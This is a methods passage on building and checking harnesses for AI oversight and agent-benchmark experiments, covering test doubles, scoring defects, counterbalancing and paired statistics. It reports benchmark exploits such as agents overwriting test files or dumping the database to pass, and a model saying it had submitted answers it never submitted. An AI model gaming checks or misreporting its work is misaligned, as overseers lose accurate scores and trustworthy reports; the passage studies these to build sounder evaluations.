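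The gate can miss defects, so the experimenter can test it by breaking the harness on purpose. Swapping the labels should stop the script at the first loop. Dropping the last patch should make `always_reject` score 1, and turning broken replies into acceptances should leave `broken_reply` with no errors. If the script finishes normally despite one of these defects, the script needs an additional check.

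### Chen's audit of a scoring function

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, tested the scoring function of τ-bench with test doubles. In this benchmark, a model works as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline while a second model plays the customer. The agent looks up and changes records in a database. To score a session, the function carries out a reference solution and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left. It also checks that the agent told the customer certain required facts. τ-bench tests agents rather than reviewers, but its scoring function does the same job as the hidden tests in an oversight experiment.

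Chen wrote eight checks. Five are *invariants*, which should hold for any task and can be checked without knowing the right answer. The other three are controls with known answers.

| Check | What should happen |
| --- | --- |
| Invariant 1 | Scoring a session leaves the database unchanged |
| Invariant 2 | Scoring it twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same database |
| Invariant 3 | Scoring sessions in a different order gives the same verdicts |
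| Invariant 4 | If scoring crashes halfway, the database returns to its earlier state and the caller receives the error |
| Invariant 5 | After a session ends, the database still holds what the agent left, and no further actions appear in the record |
| Control 1 | An agent that does nothing fails, and so does one that states the required facts without making the required changes |
| Control 2 | The reference solution passes |
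| Control 3 | An accepted alternative spelling of a required answer passes |

The invariants and the controls are both necessary. A function that passes every session without touching the database satisfies all five invariants but fails control 1. A function that damages the database after reaching the right verdict can satisfy the controls, but it fails an invariant.

To find out how well the checks work, Chen put seven classes of defect into the scoring function, one at a time. The broken function

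- changed the database and never restored it;
- restored it only if scoring finished without a crash;
- restored the database but not the record of the agent's actions;
- gave verdicts that depended on the order of the sessions;
- passed every session;
- ignored the database; or
- rejected required answers because of harmless differences in how the agent wrote them.

Chen wrote 21 broken versions and ran each one on the shop tasks, the airline tasks and a small artificial domain, for 63 combinations. In six of them, a preliminary test found no difference in behavior between the broken version and the working one. The checks detected 54 of the remaining 57, including at least one version of every class in every domain, and raised no false alarms on the repaired function.

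The three misses came from the same broken version, which hid its own crashes. Invariant 4 applies only when scoring crashes, so it recorded "not applicable" where it should have reported a violation. A gate can easily have this flaw, so it should treat a check that never ran as a failure until somebody has explained why it didn't run.

The detection rate of 54 in 57 covers only the defects that Chen thought of, and nobody knows how well the checks would do on others. The three domains also aren't independent tests, because the shop and the airline share one scoring function. Four of the eight checks (invariants 1, 2 and 5 and control 2) were individually redundant, since the other seven would have detected everything that each one did. These checks can still be useful, because invariant 5 detects the defect that did the most damage in practice.

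### The reference solution left in the database

Chen had found that defect in τ-bench during an earlier study. The scoring function records the state of the agent's database, resets the database, carries out the reference solution and compares the two results. Its verdict is correct, but it never restores the agent's version, so the database still holds the reference solution.

τ-bench's own runner uses the verdict and doesn't read the database again, so the defect has no effect on its scores. Chen's harness did something different. It scored each session separately after the session had ended, by which time the reference solution was already in the database. The function then compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

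Chen describes the problem as an integration failure because the unsafe side effect came from τ-bench and the second reading from Chen's harness. Chen does not claim that τ-bench's runner inflates its own scores.

Chen couldn't repeat the study's 4,320 sessions because the model provider offered neither a working random seed nor permanent model versions. But the harness had saved every call the agents made to the database tools, so Chen ran those calls again on a clean copy of the database and scored the result. All 33,402 tool replies matched the saved ones character for character. The replay also reproduced every original label in the 137 sessions where the agent had reached the step limit and the harness had never used the defective path.

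The harness had recorded 4,194 passes on the database check, but the replay gave 2,883. Overall success, which also requires the agent to state the right facts, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction turned 1,244 successes into failures and no failures into successes.

The same harness had scored all four agents on the same tasks, but its error inflated some scores more than others. Correcting the error lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 98.0% to about 64% and Qwen3.7-Plus from 97.7% to 73.1%, which turned a near tie into an 8.8-point lead for Qwen3.7-Plus (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). The error hid failures, so an agent that failed more often could benefit more from it. A harness error could likewise help the weaker reviewer most in an experiment that gives several reviewers identical candidates.

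When Chen later put an exact copy of the defect back into the function, invariant 5 flagged it on every task in the sample. Chen suggests that anyone who scores agents should routinely check that scoring a finished session twice gives the same verdict and leaves the final state unchanged. Neither check needs a model or a person. In this case, one session with a do-nothing agent would also have exposed the defect, provided the agent went through Chen's whole harness and not just the scoring function.

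An oversight harness could contain a similar defect. Suppose it labels each patch in the folder that reviewers later use, and leaves the hidden tests or the reference solution there. A reviewer with file access could then read the answer, so the experiment would appear to show that such reviewers are much better than those who see only the text of the patch. A spy that lists every file it can reach would reveal the leftover files, but a stub that always accepts would not.

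Chen also tried the checks on a second benchmark, AppWorld, but the attempt failed because AppWorld builds the reference result only while its own software is running a task. An outside harness therefore can't construct the correct final state that control 2 needs, and Chen reports no detection rate for AppWorld. An experimenter who builds a new harness can avoid this problem by designing it from the start to accept known solutions in the same way as real ones.

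### An agent that does nothing

The correct score for a do-nothing agent isn't always zero. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran one on the airline tasks of τ-bench. It returned empty replies and succeeded on 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

The harness worked as its developers intended. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed. The right response is to leave the database alone, so an agent that never does anything passes all of these tasks. The same agent would pass a far smaller share of the shop tasks, where only 6% of requests are impossible.

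This agent corresponds to the reviewer that always accepts, which scores 60% when 60% of the candidates are correct. In both cases, the experimenter should work out the expected score from the mix of tasks before running the double. A score of 38% on the airline tasks means that the harness follows its own rules, and a higher score would suggest a defect like the one in Chen's harness. The experimenter should also publish the 38%, because otherwise a reader might think that 35% shows some skill at customer service.

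Doubles that try to exploit the harness can find other problems. On a small share of τ-bench tasks, the scoring function checks the agent's reply for specific text from the database, so an agent can pass by copying the entire database into its reply. Zhu and colleagues found that agents in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, could overwrite the test file. An agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. An oversight harness that lets reviewers run code should include a double that tries to read the labels and change the tests, and the gate should require both attempts to fail.

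Even an ordinary agent can expose a shortcut. While revising CVE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to attack websites, Zhu and colleagues noticed in several trial runs that agents always passed the check for one kind of attack. Agents were supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but they could get the same credit by contacting the server directly. Closing this route lowered the agents' success rates by 10%.

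### Replaying correct actions

Experimenters also need to know that the harness gives full marks to a correct performance. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a benchmark of financial tasks at a construction company, such as assigning costs to the right job or preparing payroll records. Agents work in simulated versions of the company's software, and the scoring program checks that they made the necessary changes and no forbidden ones. Agents must prepare payments but leave them for a person to approve, so an agent that sends a payment fails even if the payment is correct.

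Before running any models, Srivastava replayed the correct sequence of actions for each of the 40 tasks in the main runnable set. The replay scored 1.0 on every task. A policy that did nothing scored 0 on all of them, as expected, because every task requires some change.

Srivastava admitted a task to the set only if its replay scored 1.0. This kept broken tasks out, but it also means the perfect score reflects how the tasks were selected. The result doesn't cover the benchmark's 960 tasks that exist only as written specifications. For *Harness-Bench*, a set of 300 office and programming tasks, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) also ran a reference solution for each task and confirmed that it received full credit.

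A replay can also test whether a harness is stable. Srivastava reports that replaying the correct actions on two of the tasks succeeded in all five runs. The real models often failed to repeat their successes. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, succeeded in 67% of individual attempts but completed only 38% of the tasks in all five runs. If the replay had been equally unreliable, nobody could have told how much of that drop came from the simulated software.

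In an oversight experiment, one useful test double is a stored review that names the fault correctly. The harness should give this review full credit on every run, in every condition and in every format that the instructions allow.

### Scripted strategies in SciResearch-Eval

The doubles described so far have an exact expected score. A double can also be a script that follows a simple strategy whose exact score is hard to predict, and the experimenter can check whether better strategies score higher. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, did this for a benchmark of scientific judgment.

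An agent in this benchmark measures the thermal properties of a material by heating a simulated sample and fitting a simpler simulator to the results. In some tasks, the simpler simulator is too coarse or leaves out some of the physics, such as heat escaping through the sides. In others, it has no such flaws. For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. The *interval score* is the width of the range, plus a large penalty if the range misses the true value, so lower scores are better.

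Before running any models, the researchers wrote scripts that followed different strategies and set conditions that the scores had to meet. These are some of the results, all from tasks reserved for development:

| What the gate required | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A script with access to the truth beats a careful one, which beats one that trusts every fit | Interval scores of 0.009, 0.018 and 1.54 |
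| A script that always rejects the simulator fails when nothing is wrong | Right in 0% of those tasks |
| A script that always blames coarse settings succeeds only when they are the cause | Right in 100% of tasks with coarse settings, 0% of tasks with missing physics |
| When the settings are coarse and physics is missing, correcting the settings isn't enough | Ranges contained the truth 0% of the time, compared with 47% for a more cautious script |
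| Comparing all the simulators on offer beats keeping the first one that fits | Chose the right one in 100% and 83% of tasks |

Every condition held, but the table also shows that a required ranking can hold even when the differences are small or all the scores are poor. The shortcut in the last row still chose the right simulator 83% of the time, so those tasks do little to separate careful agents from hasty ones. The cautious script in the row above did better than its rival, but its ranges contained the truth only 47% of the time, when they should have done so 95% of the time.

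Scripted strategies would be useful in oversight experiments too. One script could reject the longest 40 of the 100 patches, another every patch that adds no tests, and a third every patch with a short description. None of these scripts checks whether the code is correct, so if one scores well above 50% on balanced accuracy, a real reviewer could also do so without checking the code. The experimenter should then try to remove the cue, or at least report the script's score beside the models' scores.

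### What the doubles leave untested

A harness can pass all these checks and still be useless for studying oversight. If all 40 faults were misspelled variable names, each double in the first table would still get the right score. The doubles confirm that candidates, verdicts and labels reach the right places and that better verdicts get better scores. Scripts that follow shortcuts test somewhat more, but only for the shortcuts that somebody thought of. No stand-in for the reviewer can show whether the faults resemble the ones that matter in real work, because that depends on the candidates.

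Doubles also produce much tidier output than models. A stub returns "accept" or "reject" in exactly the format its programmer chose. A model may write "I can't accept this patch", which a carelessly written program could read as an acceptance because it contains the word "accept". It may also reverse its verdict halfway through a reply, wrap the verdict in extra formatting, or use up its allowance before reaching one.

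An early version of Srivastava's CFAgentBench harness made agents call every tool through one general command. One model adapted to this, but another tried to call the tools by their own names and scored near zero. That score was an artifact of the software, and Srivastava got a usable measurement only after letting models call each tool by name. A replay of correct actions can't reveal such a problem, because whoever writes the replay uses the format that the harness expects.

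Weston and colleagues had a thorough gate, but two of their harness's assumptions failed with newer models. When an agent reached its limit on input text, the harness removed every tool except the one for submitting an answer. Claude Fable 5.2 rejected this change to its tool list, so the researchers had to enforce the rule differently.

The other failure involved Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. In 33 of 198 runs, it reached the limit without submitting an answer, though in 16 of those it wrote that it had submitted one. When the researchers doubled the limit and repeated the 33 runs, it submitted an answer in 22. A script would never have reached the limit, because it doesn't write long chains of reasoning.

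The experimenter therefore still needs a small pilot with a real model, preferably with every model and condition in the planned comparison. The pilot should use candidates from outside the final set, so that nobody adjusts the harness after seeing results that will count. With 30 replies per condition, the chance of seeing at least one example of a problem is 96% (1 − 0.90³⁰) if it affects 10% of replies, but only 26% if it affects 1%. The harness should keep counting errors and saving raw replies during the main experiment, because the pilot can easily miss rare problems.

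Someone should read the pilot's raw replies next to the verdicts the harness extracted from them. Each odd reply can then become a new stub. If a model answers "I can't accept this patch", the experimenter can store that sentence, label it "reject" by hand, and add it to the gate. Someone should also check unusual scores. Zhu and colleagues recommend investigating cases where agents consistently fail easy tasks, which may be impossible, and cases where they succeed only on hard ones, which may contain a shortcut.

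## Repeated review of the same item: memory, order and paired statistics

Giving every condition the same candidates creates a problem when the reviewers are people, because they remember what they found. An engineer who has noticed that `value in (True, False)` accepts 1 will already know the fault when reviewing that patch a week later under different instructions, which gives the second condition an advantage.

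Radiologists face the same memory problem when they compare two ways of displaying a scan. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) summarises research on how long readers remember images. When readers saw sets of about 20 to 40 images again within a few days, they recognised the images slightly more often than chance. A gap of 50 days was enough to remove conscious memory of them. With non-medical pictures, recognition dropped sharply over the first month, but people still remembered some a year later.

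Reviewers probably remember faults in code better than they remember scans, because an engineer who has worked out why a program fails can remember the explanation as well as what the code looked like. A gap between reviews that is long enough in radiology may therefore be too short for code review.

### Different people in each condition

The safest remedy is to use different people in each condition, so that nobody reviews a candidate twice. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) did this to find out whether reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining favor well-known authors. They randomly split the reviewers into a single-blind pool, which could see who had written each paper, and a double-blind pool, which couldn't. They planned to give each paper two reviewers from each pool, but 47 of the 500 papers received only three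 reviews.

Tomkins and colleagues used the double-blind reviews to estimate each paper's quality. Among papers of equal estimated quality, the odds of a favorable single-blind review were 2.10 times as high if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. That would raise a 30% chance of a favorable review to 47%. The odds were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author and 1.58 times as high for papers with an author from a top university.

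Some of this effect may come from how papers were assigned. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and single-blind reviewers preferred those from top universities and companies. A single-blind reviewer may have bid for a paper out of respect for the author's earlier work, and a double-blind reviewer because of its topic. An experimenter can avoid this by assigning reviewers at random.

The estimate of quality is also rough, because two double-blind reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If papers from top companies are better on average, some of the apparent favoritism may be a real difference in quality.

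Some people are better reviewers than others, so using different people in each condition adds noise. With only five engineers per condition, one exceptional engineer could decide the result. Having the same people work in both conditions removes this noise, but then the order of the conditions matters.

### Counterbalancing and carry-over

In a *counterbalanced* experiment, half the reviewers start with condition A and half with condition B. Suppose B's true advantage is d points and reviewers gain g points from seeing a candidate a second time. Those who do A first show a difference of d + g in B's favor, and those who do B first show d − g. The average is d, so the memory effect cancels out.

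Averaging the two orders cancels the effect of repetition only if the gain from a second review is the same in both. Suppose condition B adds the agent's log and has a true advantage of 20 points. Reviewers who start without the log gain 5 points from repetition, but those who start with it gain 15 because they remember what it said. The measured advantage of B is then 25 points in the first group and 5 in the second, which averages to 15 instead of 20. If one condition reveals something that people can't forget, the experimenter needs different people for each condition.

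A long gap between readings doesn't replace counterbalancing. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, neuroradiologists looked for bleeding on scans in a brightly lit room, then read the same scans in a standard reading room more than six months later. They probably remembered little about the scans, but they all had at least six more months of experience at the second reading, and that could have hidden a benefit of the bright room.

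Haygood and colleagues found 68 published experiments in which memory could have affected the results. Only 22 used counterbalancing, and 15 showed at least one condition in the same position to every reader. The median gap between readings was 14 days.

People can also work in both conditions without seeing any candidate twice:

| | Patches 1–50 | Patches 51–100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers in group 1 | With the log | Without the log |
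| Engineers in group 2 | Without the log | With the log |

Each patch appears in both conditions, and each engineer works in both. Averaging over the two groups cancels differences in skill between the groups and in difficulty between the sets of patches. Basili and Selby's 1987 experiment with testing techniques followed the same principle.

This arrangement prevents people from remembering a candidate, but working under one condition can still change how they behave in the next, an effect called *carry-over*. An engineer who has just found a serious fault using a log may read the next patch more suspiciously. The WSDM organisers considered having each person review some papers with names and some without, but decided against it partly because reviewers might start comparing how they treated the two groups.

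*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of design to test whether people read code differently when they think an AI wrote it. Thirty-two software practitioners each reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. Humans had written all the code, but in two of each participant's files, a label attributed certain passages to an invented AI tool. Other participants saw the same passages without the label. The study used eight different orders, with four participants in each.

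Participants spent longer looking at labeled passages. The increase was largest for a 25-line passage, at about 15 seconds or 60%. The average distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers treat as a measure of thoroughness, didn't change. The analysis showed no clear effect of order or carry-over, though this doesn't rule one out.

The label also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it in their review. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, regardless of who participants thought had written the code. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure whether participants found them, so the experiment can't show whether the label helps people find more faults.

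### Crossed and split-plot designs in radiology

Radiology has the most developed methods for experiments in which several people review the same items. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires studies with multiple readers and multiple cases before a new imaging test can be sold. In a *fully crossed* study, every reader interprets every case with both imaging methods, often with at least a month between readings of the same case.

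Having every reader interpret every case with both methods takes a lot of the readers' time. With 20 readers and 300 cases, it requires 12,000 readings. A *split-plot* study divides the readers and cases into groups, and each group of readers interprets only its own cases. The comparison is still paired if the same readers use both methods on the same cases.

*Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) proved that the paired split-plot design is more precise than the fully crossed design for the same number of readers and readings. The split-plot design can also match the crossed design's statistical power with fewer readers. However, it requires more cases with a verified diagnosis.

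Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, gives a formula that explains the gain. Performance here is AUC, which is the same measure as the AUROC in the self-attribution experiments. With R readers in G groups,

variance of the difference in AUC = V₁/R + V₂/G

V₁ covers the variation that averages out over readers, and V₂ covers the variation readers share because they interpret the same cases. If a set happens to contain several cases that suit one imaging method, every reader's results shift in the same direction. Adding readers to the same set doesn't average out this shift, but adding groups with their own cases does.

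Suppose V₁ = 0.02, V₂ = 0.002 and there are 20 readers. With one group, the variance is 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003. With four groups, it is 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0015. Each reader does the same amount of work, but the experimenter needs four times as many cases.

Gallas illustrates the trade-off with VIPER, a study of digital and film mammography. The table compares the split-plot design for one part of the study with a fully crossed alternative, both with 20 readers:

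| | Split-plot | Fully crossed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers per reader / in total | 20 / 80 | 30 / 30 |
| Cancer-free cases per reader / in total | 154 / 308 | 308 / 308 |
| Standard error of AUC | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Standard error of sensitivity | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| Standard error of specificity | 0.040 | 0.039 |

Specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that readers correctly clear. The split-plot design estimates specificity about as precisely as the crossed design, with half as many readings of the same 308 cases. It estimates sensitivity more precisely, even though each reader sees fewer cancers, because it includes 80 different cancers instead of 30.

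The same trade-off applies to oversight experiments. If engineers' time is the main expense, dividing the candidates among groups of engineers makes sense. If the reviewers are models, an extra review may cost much less than labeling another candidate, so every model should review every candidate. Gallas suggests that at least three readers review each case, and that each reader review at least 20 cases with the disease and 20 without it.

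VIPER also found that when a set contained a larger share of cancers, readers on average flagged a higher percentage of both the women with cancer and the women without it. Human reviewers may likewise become more suspicious if half the candidates are faulty, so their catch and false-alarm rates might both be lower in ordinary work. VIPER found no difference in AUC between the two imaging methods, regardless of the share of cancers.

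### Repeated runs of a model

A model that starts a new session for each candidate remembers nothing from earlier reviews, so the experimenter doesn't have to worry about order. Order can matter again if one session covers several candidates or the software keeps notes between sessions.

A model can give different verdicts on the same candidate each time it runs. Running it several times gives a better estimate of how often it catches that candidate's fault, but doesn't show how it handles other faults.

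Suppose a set has 50 faulty candidates. The model catches half of them with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, so its expected catch rate is 60%. The variance of these probabilities between candidates is 0.09, and the average variance between runs on the same candidate is 0.15. With n candidates drawn at random and m runs on each,

variance of the catch rate = 0.09/n + 0.15/(n × m)

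| Reviews | Standard error of the catch rate |
| --- | --- |
| 50 candidates, 1 run each | 6.9 points |
| 50 candidates, 5 runs each | 4.9 points |
| 50 candidates, unlimited runs | 4.2 points |
| 250 candidates, 1 run each | 3.1 points |

An experimenter who treats the 250 reviews in the second row as 250 separate candidates will report a standard error of 3.1 points instead of 4.9. This makes chance differences look significant too often.

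The simplest solution is to average each candidate's runs first. If model A catches a fault in four of five runs and model B in two of five, that candidate contributes one difference of 0.4. The experimenter then analyses the 50 differences. Song did the equivalent by basing the tests on the 30 pieces of work instead of the 90 sessions in each condition. Another option is a *cluster bootstrap*, in which a program repeatedly draws candidates at random with replacement, keeping all of each candidate's runs together, and recalculates the result each time.

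Candidates can also be related to one another. The 30 leaderboard patches for the Pylint task all failed the same overly strict test, so they don't count as 30 independent pieces of evidence. If a set includes several patches for each task, the experimenter should group them by task.

### What pairing gains

Reviewing the same candidates does more than remove the candidate effect. It also makes the comparison more precise, because both reviewers tend to find the same candidates easy or hard. For scores A and B on the same candidate,

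variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If both scores have variance s² and their correlation is r, the average difference over n candidates has variance 2s²(1 − r)/n. With separate sets of candidates, r is zero. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of candidates would.

Suppose two models each review the same 200 faulty candidates once:

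| | B catches | B misses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A catches | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| A misses | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

A's catch rate is 70% and B's is 62%. *McNemar's test* uses only the 44 candidates on which they disagree. If the two models had the same catch rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, so the 44 should split roughly evenly. The test statistic is

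(30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 256/44 = 5.82

Comparing this with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives p ≈ 0.016. If A and B had the same catch rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. If there are only a few disagreements, the experimenter should use the exact binomial version of the test.

Treating the results as coming from two separate sets of 200 candidates gives p ≈ 0.09, so the difference is no longer significant. The two models' catches have a correlation of 0.52, and accounting for it reduces the standard error of the 8-point difference from 4.7 points to 3.3.

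The same test on the correct candidates compares the false-alarm rates.

### Disagreements and statistical power

Removing 100 of the candidates that both models caught, or adding 1,000 more, would leave the McNemar statistic at 5.82. An experimenter with a large set may therefore still learn little about which reviewer is better if most of the candidates are very easy or nearly impossible.

The *power* of an experiment is its chance of detecting a real difference. If A is right in two thirds of the disagreements, the experimenter needs about 69 disagreements for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Getting that many takes about 314 faulty candidates if the models disagree on 22% of them, as in the example, and 1,380 if they disagree on only 5%.

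For a significant result, the disagreements also have to lean clearly one way. If A had caught 60 faults that B missed, and B had caught 44 that A missed, A would still lead by 8 points, but the statistic would fall to 256/104 = 2.46 (p ≈ 0.12). A small pilot can show how often the reviewers disagree, but gives only a rough idea of which way the disagreements lean.

The number of human reviewers matters as well. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) used data from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. From these data, they calculated how many patients a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. It would need 170 patients with six radiologists and 213 with five. With three, even 2,000 patients wouldn't be enough.

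These figures are for a conclusion about radiologists and patients in general. A study that is only about its own readers needs considerably fewer patients. A company comparing two particular models is usually doing this second kind of study, because it wants to know about only those models. A company comparing two ways for engineers to review code probably wants the result to hold for engineers who weren't in the experiment, so it needs to test more than a few engineers.

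### When a difference is not significant

In the MRI study, the average AUC was 0.941 for one kind of scan and 0.897 for the other. The difference of 0.044 had a p-value of 0.0517, just above the usual cutoff, and a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.088. Calling the two methods equally good would be a serious mistake, because the data fit a large difference better than no difference.

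To show that two reviewers are about equally good, the experimenter first chooses a *margin*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. *Two one-sided tests* then check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and a third model, C, reviews the same 200 faulty candidates. A catches 12 faults that C misses, and C catches 10 that A misses, so A leads by 1 point. At the 0.05 level, the tests reject a lead of 5 points or more for both A (p ≈ 0.044) and C (p ≈ 0.005), so the models are equivalent within that margin.

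Now suppose the set had only 40 faulty candidates, with 3 that only A catches and 2 that only C catches. The difference is again far from significant. But the 90% confidence interval runs from about 7 points in C's favor to 12 in A's, so equivalence within 5 points is far from established. (Two one-sided tests at the 5% level give the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin.)

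The experimenter has to base the margin on the practical consequences of a difference and choose it before seeing the results. Farrag's 15-point margin for visible defects, for example, may be too wide for a team that guards a payment system. *Noninferiority and Equivalence Evaluation of Clinical Performance*, which compared ways to produce mammograms, used a margin of 10 points and tried a stricter one of 5 only afterwards.

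### Many comparisons

Four reviewers make six pairs. If all four are equally good and the experimenter tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding can approach 30%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the six p-values has to be below 0.0083. The earlier result for A and B (p ≈ 0.016) would no longer count as significant. For three comparisons, the correction gives the 98.33% interval that Farrag reported.

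*Holm's method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences. The experimenter sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Suppose the six values are 0.004, 0.0095, 0.016, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60. Only 0.004 is significant under Bonferroni. Holm's method adds 0.0095, which is below 0.05/5 = 0.01, and stops at 0.016, which is above 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

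The experimenter can avoid most of this problem by naming one main comparison in advance, testing it at the full 5% level, and presenting the others as exploratory.

### Failed and refused reviews

A review may be missing because a call timed out, a model declined the task or a person dropped out. How the experimenter counts these cases can decide the result. Suppose 20 of B's misses in the table of 200 faulty candidates were refusals, and A caught 10 of those 20 faults.

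| Rule for refusals | Candidates | A's catch rate | B's catch rate | McNemar's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as a miss | 200 | 70% | 62% | p ≈ 0.016 |
| Drop the candidate for both models | 180 | 72% | 69% | p ≈ 0.30 |

Both rules are defensible, and the choice depends on what the team wants to measure. A team that would merge any patch the reviewer doesn't reject should count refusals as misses, because the fault gets through. Dropping the candidates that either model refused shows how the models compare when both give a verdict. Dropping them only for B would be a mistake, because the two models would then be scored on different candidates. If a refusal sends the patch to an engineer, the team should report refusals separately, since they take the engineer's time even when the patch is correct.

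Technical failures are weak evidence of a reviewer's judgment, so repeating those calls is reasonable. The limit on retries should be the same in every condition, and the harness shouldn't retry a call just because the reply was a refusal, since that would give extra attempts to a model that often refuses.

The experimenter should put these rules for missing data in the analysis plan before the first review, but missing data can still bias the results. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, 76 readers completed both sessions, but the main analysis included only the 33 who gave usable answers for all 12 examinations in the second session. The researchers had set this rule in advance, but the 33 may still have been more careful than the other 43. Reporting the number of missing reviews in each condition and repeating the analysis under other reasonable rules helps show how much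 the conclusion depends on the missing reviews and the rule chosen.

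## What happens when the work responds to the review

In a fixed candidate set, the work stays the same no matter what the reviewer says. In ordinary use, an engineer who receives a review changes the patch. Engineers may write differently when they expect a review, perhaps adding more tests because the reviewer usually asks for them, or taking less care because they think somebody else will catch the mistakes. If developers use a reviewer's verdicts to train a model, those verdicts affect everything the model writes afterwards. An experiment with fixed candidates excludes all these effects.

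To measure the effect of expecting a review, an experimenter has to tell authors about the review before they start, so the work will differ between conditions. The obvious design is to assign authors to conditions at random. Revision is easier to study because it begins after the draft exists.

### One draft, several revisions

In a *branching design*, the experimenter gives every reviewer a copy of each stored draft. The reviewers comment on their copies, the same reviser (a person or model) edits every copy in response, and the experimenter grades the results with the same hidden tests. The reviser also receives one more copy without useful feedback, for example with only a request to check the work again.

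*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses the core of this design. Each review tool comments on the same patches, and the same coding agent revises them. The tests check for problems that human reviewers had raised, and a tool gets credit if the revision makes one of these tests pass. It gets no credit for finding a real problem that the human reviewers missed.

Suppose a team has 100 drafts, of which 60 are correct and 40 faulty, and gets these (invented) results:

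| Branch | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Correct at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No revision | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Revision without useful feedback | 10 | 3 | 67 |
| Revision after reviewer A | 22 | 9 | 73 |
| Revision after reviewer B | 18 | 2 | 76 |

Reviewer A's comments lead to more fixes, but B's branch ends with more correct patches because it does less damage. With base rate b, a share g of faulty drafts fixed and a share h of correct drafts broken,

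share correct at the end = b × g + (1 − b) × (1 − h)

With these values of g and h, A's branch would do better if more than about 54% of the drafts were faulty. The team should therefore use drafts that are faulty about as often as those in its real work.

The branch without useful feedback is also needed to separate the effect of the review from what the reviser would have fixed anyway. A's branch gains 13 patches over the original drafts, but the reviser would have gained 7 without A's comments, so the review accounts for only 6.

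Comparing the same work before and after review can't make that distinction. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) planned 48 workflows based on 12 GitHub issues, in which a model from another provider reviews a patch before its final version. It reports the share of patches whose test result changed and the net change in the pass rate. For reviewer A, the share would be 31% (22 fixed and 9 broken) and the net change 13 points. The paper presents both as descriptive statistics that don't identify a causal effect.

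A branching experiment is noisier than a comparison of verdicts, because a model can revise the same draft differently each time. The experimenter should run several revisions per branch and average their results for each draft. The labels are also less certain, because adjudicators can check a stored set of drafts in advance but not the new patches that each branch produces. Tests that sort the drafts correctly may still mislabel the revisions.

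### Review of correct code

*How AI code review can make correct code worse*, published in April 2026 on the blog of the AI company Imbue, reports the company's own experiment with this kind of revision. One agent wrote patches for Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a second reviewed them, and a third revised them without seeing the hidden tests. The average score didn't change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials the score didn't change at all.

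To see whether review did damage, Imbue took 15 patches that already passed all the tests. The reviewer raised issues with 8 of them. Six issues were requests for more tests, and two concerned possible errors in the code. After revision, one of the 15 patches no longer passed. With so few patches, the 95% interval for the regression rate runs from about 0.2% to 32%. The experiment also compared each revision only with its draft, so the regression might have happened without the review.

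In one example from the study, a reasonable review comment led to a regression. Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colour values, and the reviewer pointed out that the patch added no tests. The reviser, the weaker model Claude Sonnet, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding calculation. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet decided that its changes hadn't caused the failure. An experiment with fixed candidates could have counted the comment as valid but would have missed the regression.

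Imbue also varied the length of the comments. The full version had more than 6,000 characters, including detailed reasoning, and the summary had fewer than 1,000. These are the numbers of lines that the revisers changed in 64 trials on 16 tasks:

| Reviser and comments | Average lines changed | Largest change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet, full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet, summary | 19 | 160 |
| Opus, full | 11 | 58 |
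| Opus, summary | 9 | 52 |

If each row covers 16 trials, Sonnet's largest change accounts for 21 of the 46 lines in the first average. Without the largest change in each row, Sonnet's averages would be about 26 and 10, so the difference doesn't depend on a single outlier.

A larger revision can score worse than a smaller one, as happened in one task involving Ansible, a tool for configuring computers. The draft passed 16 of 17 tests. When Sonnet received the summary, it changed four lines and the score stayed the same. When it received the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files and the score fell to 8.

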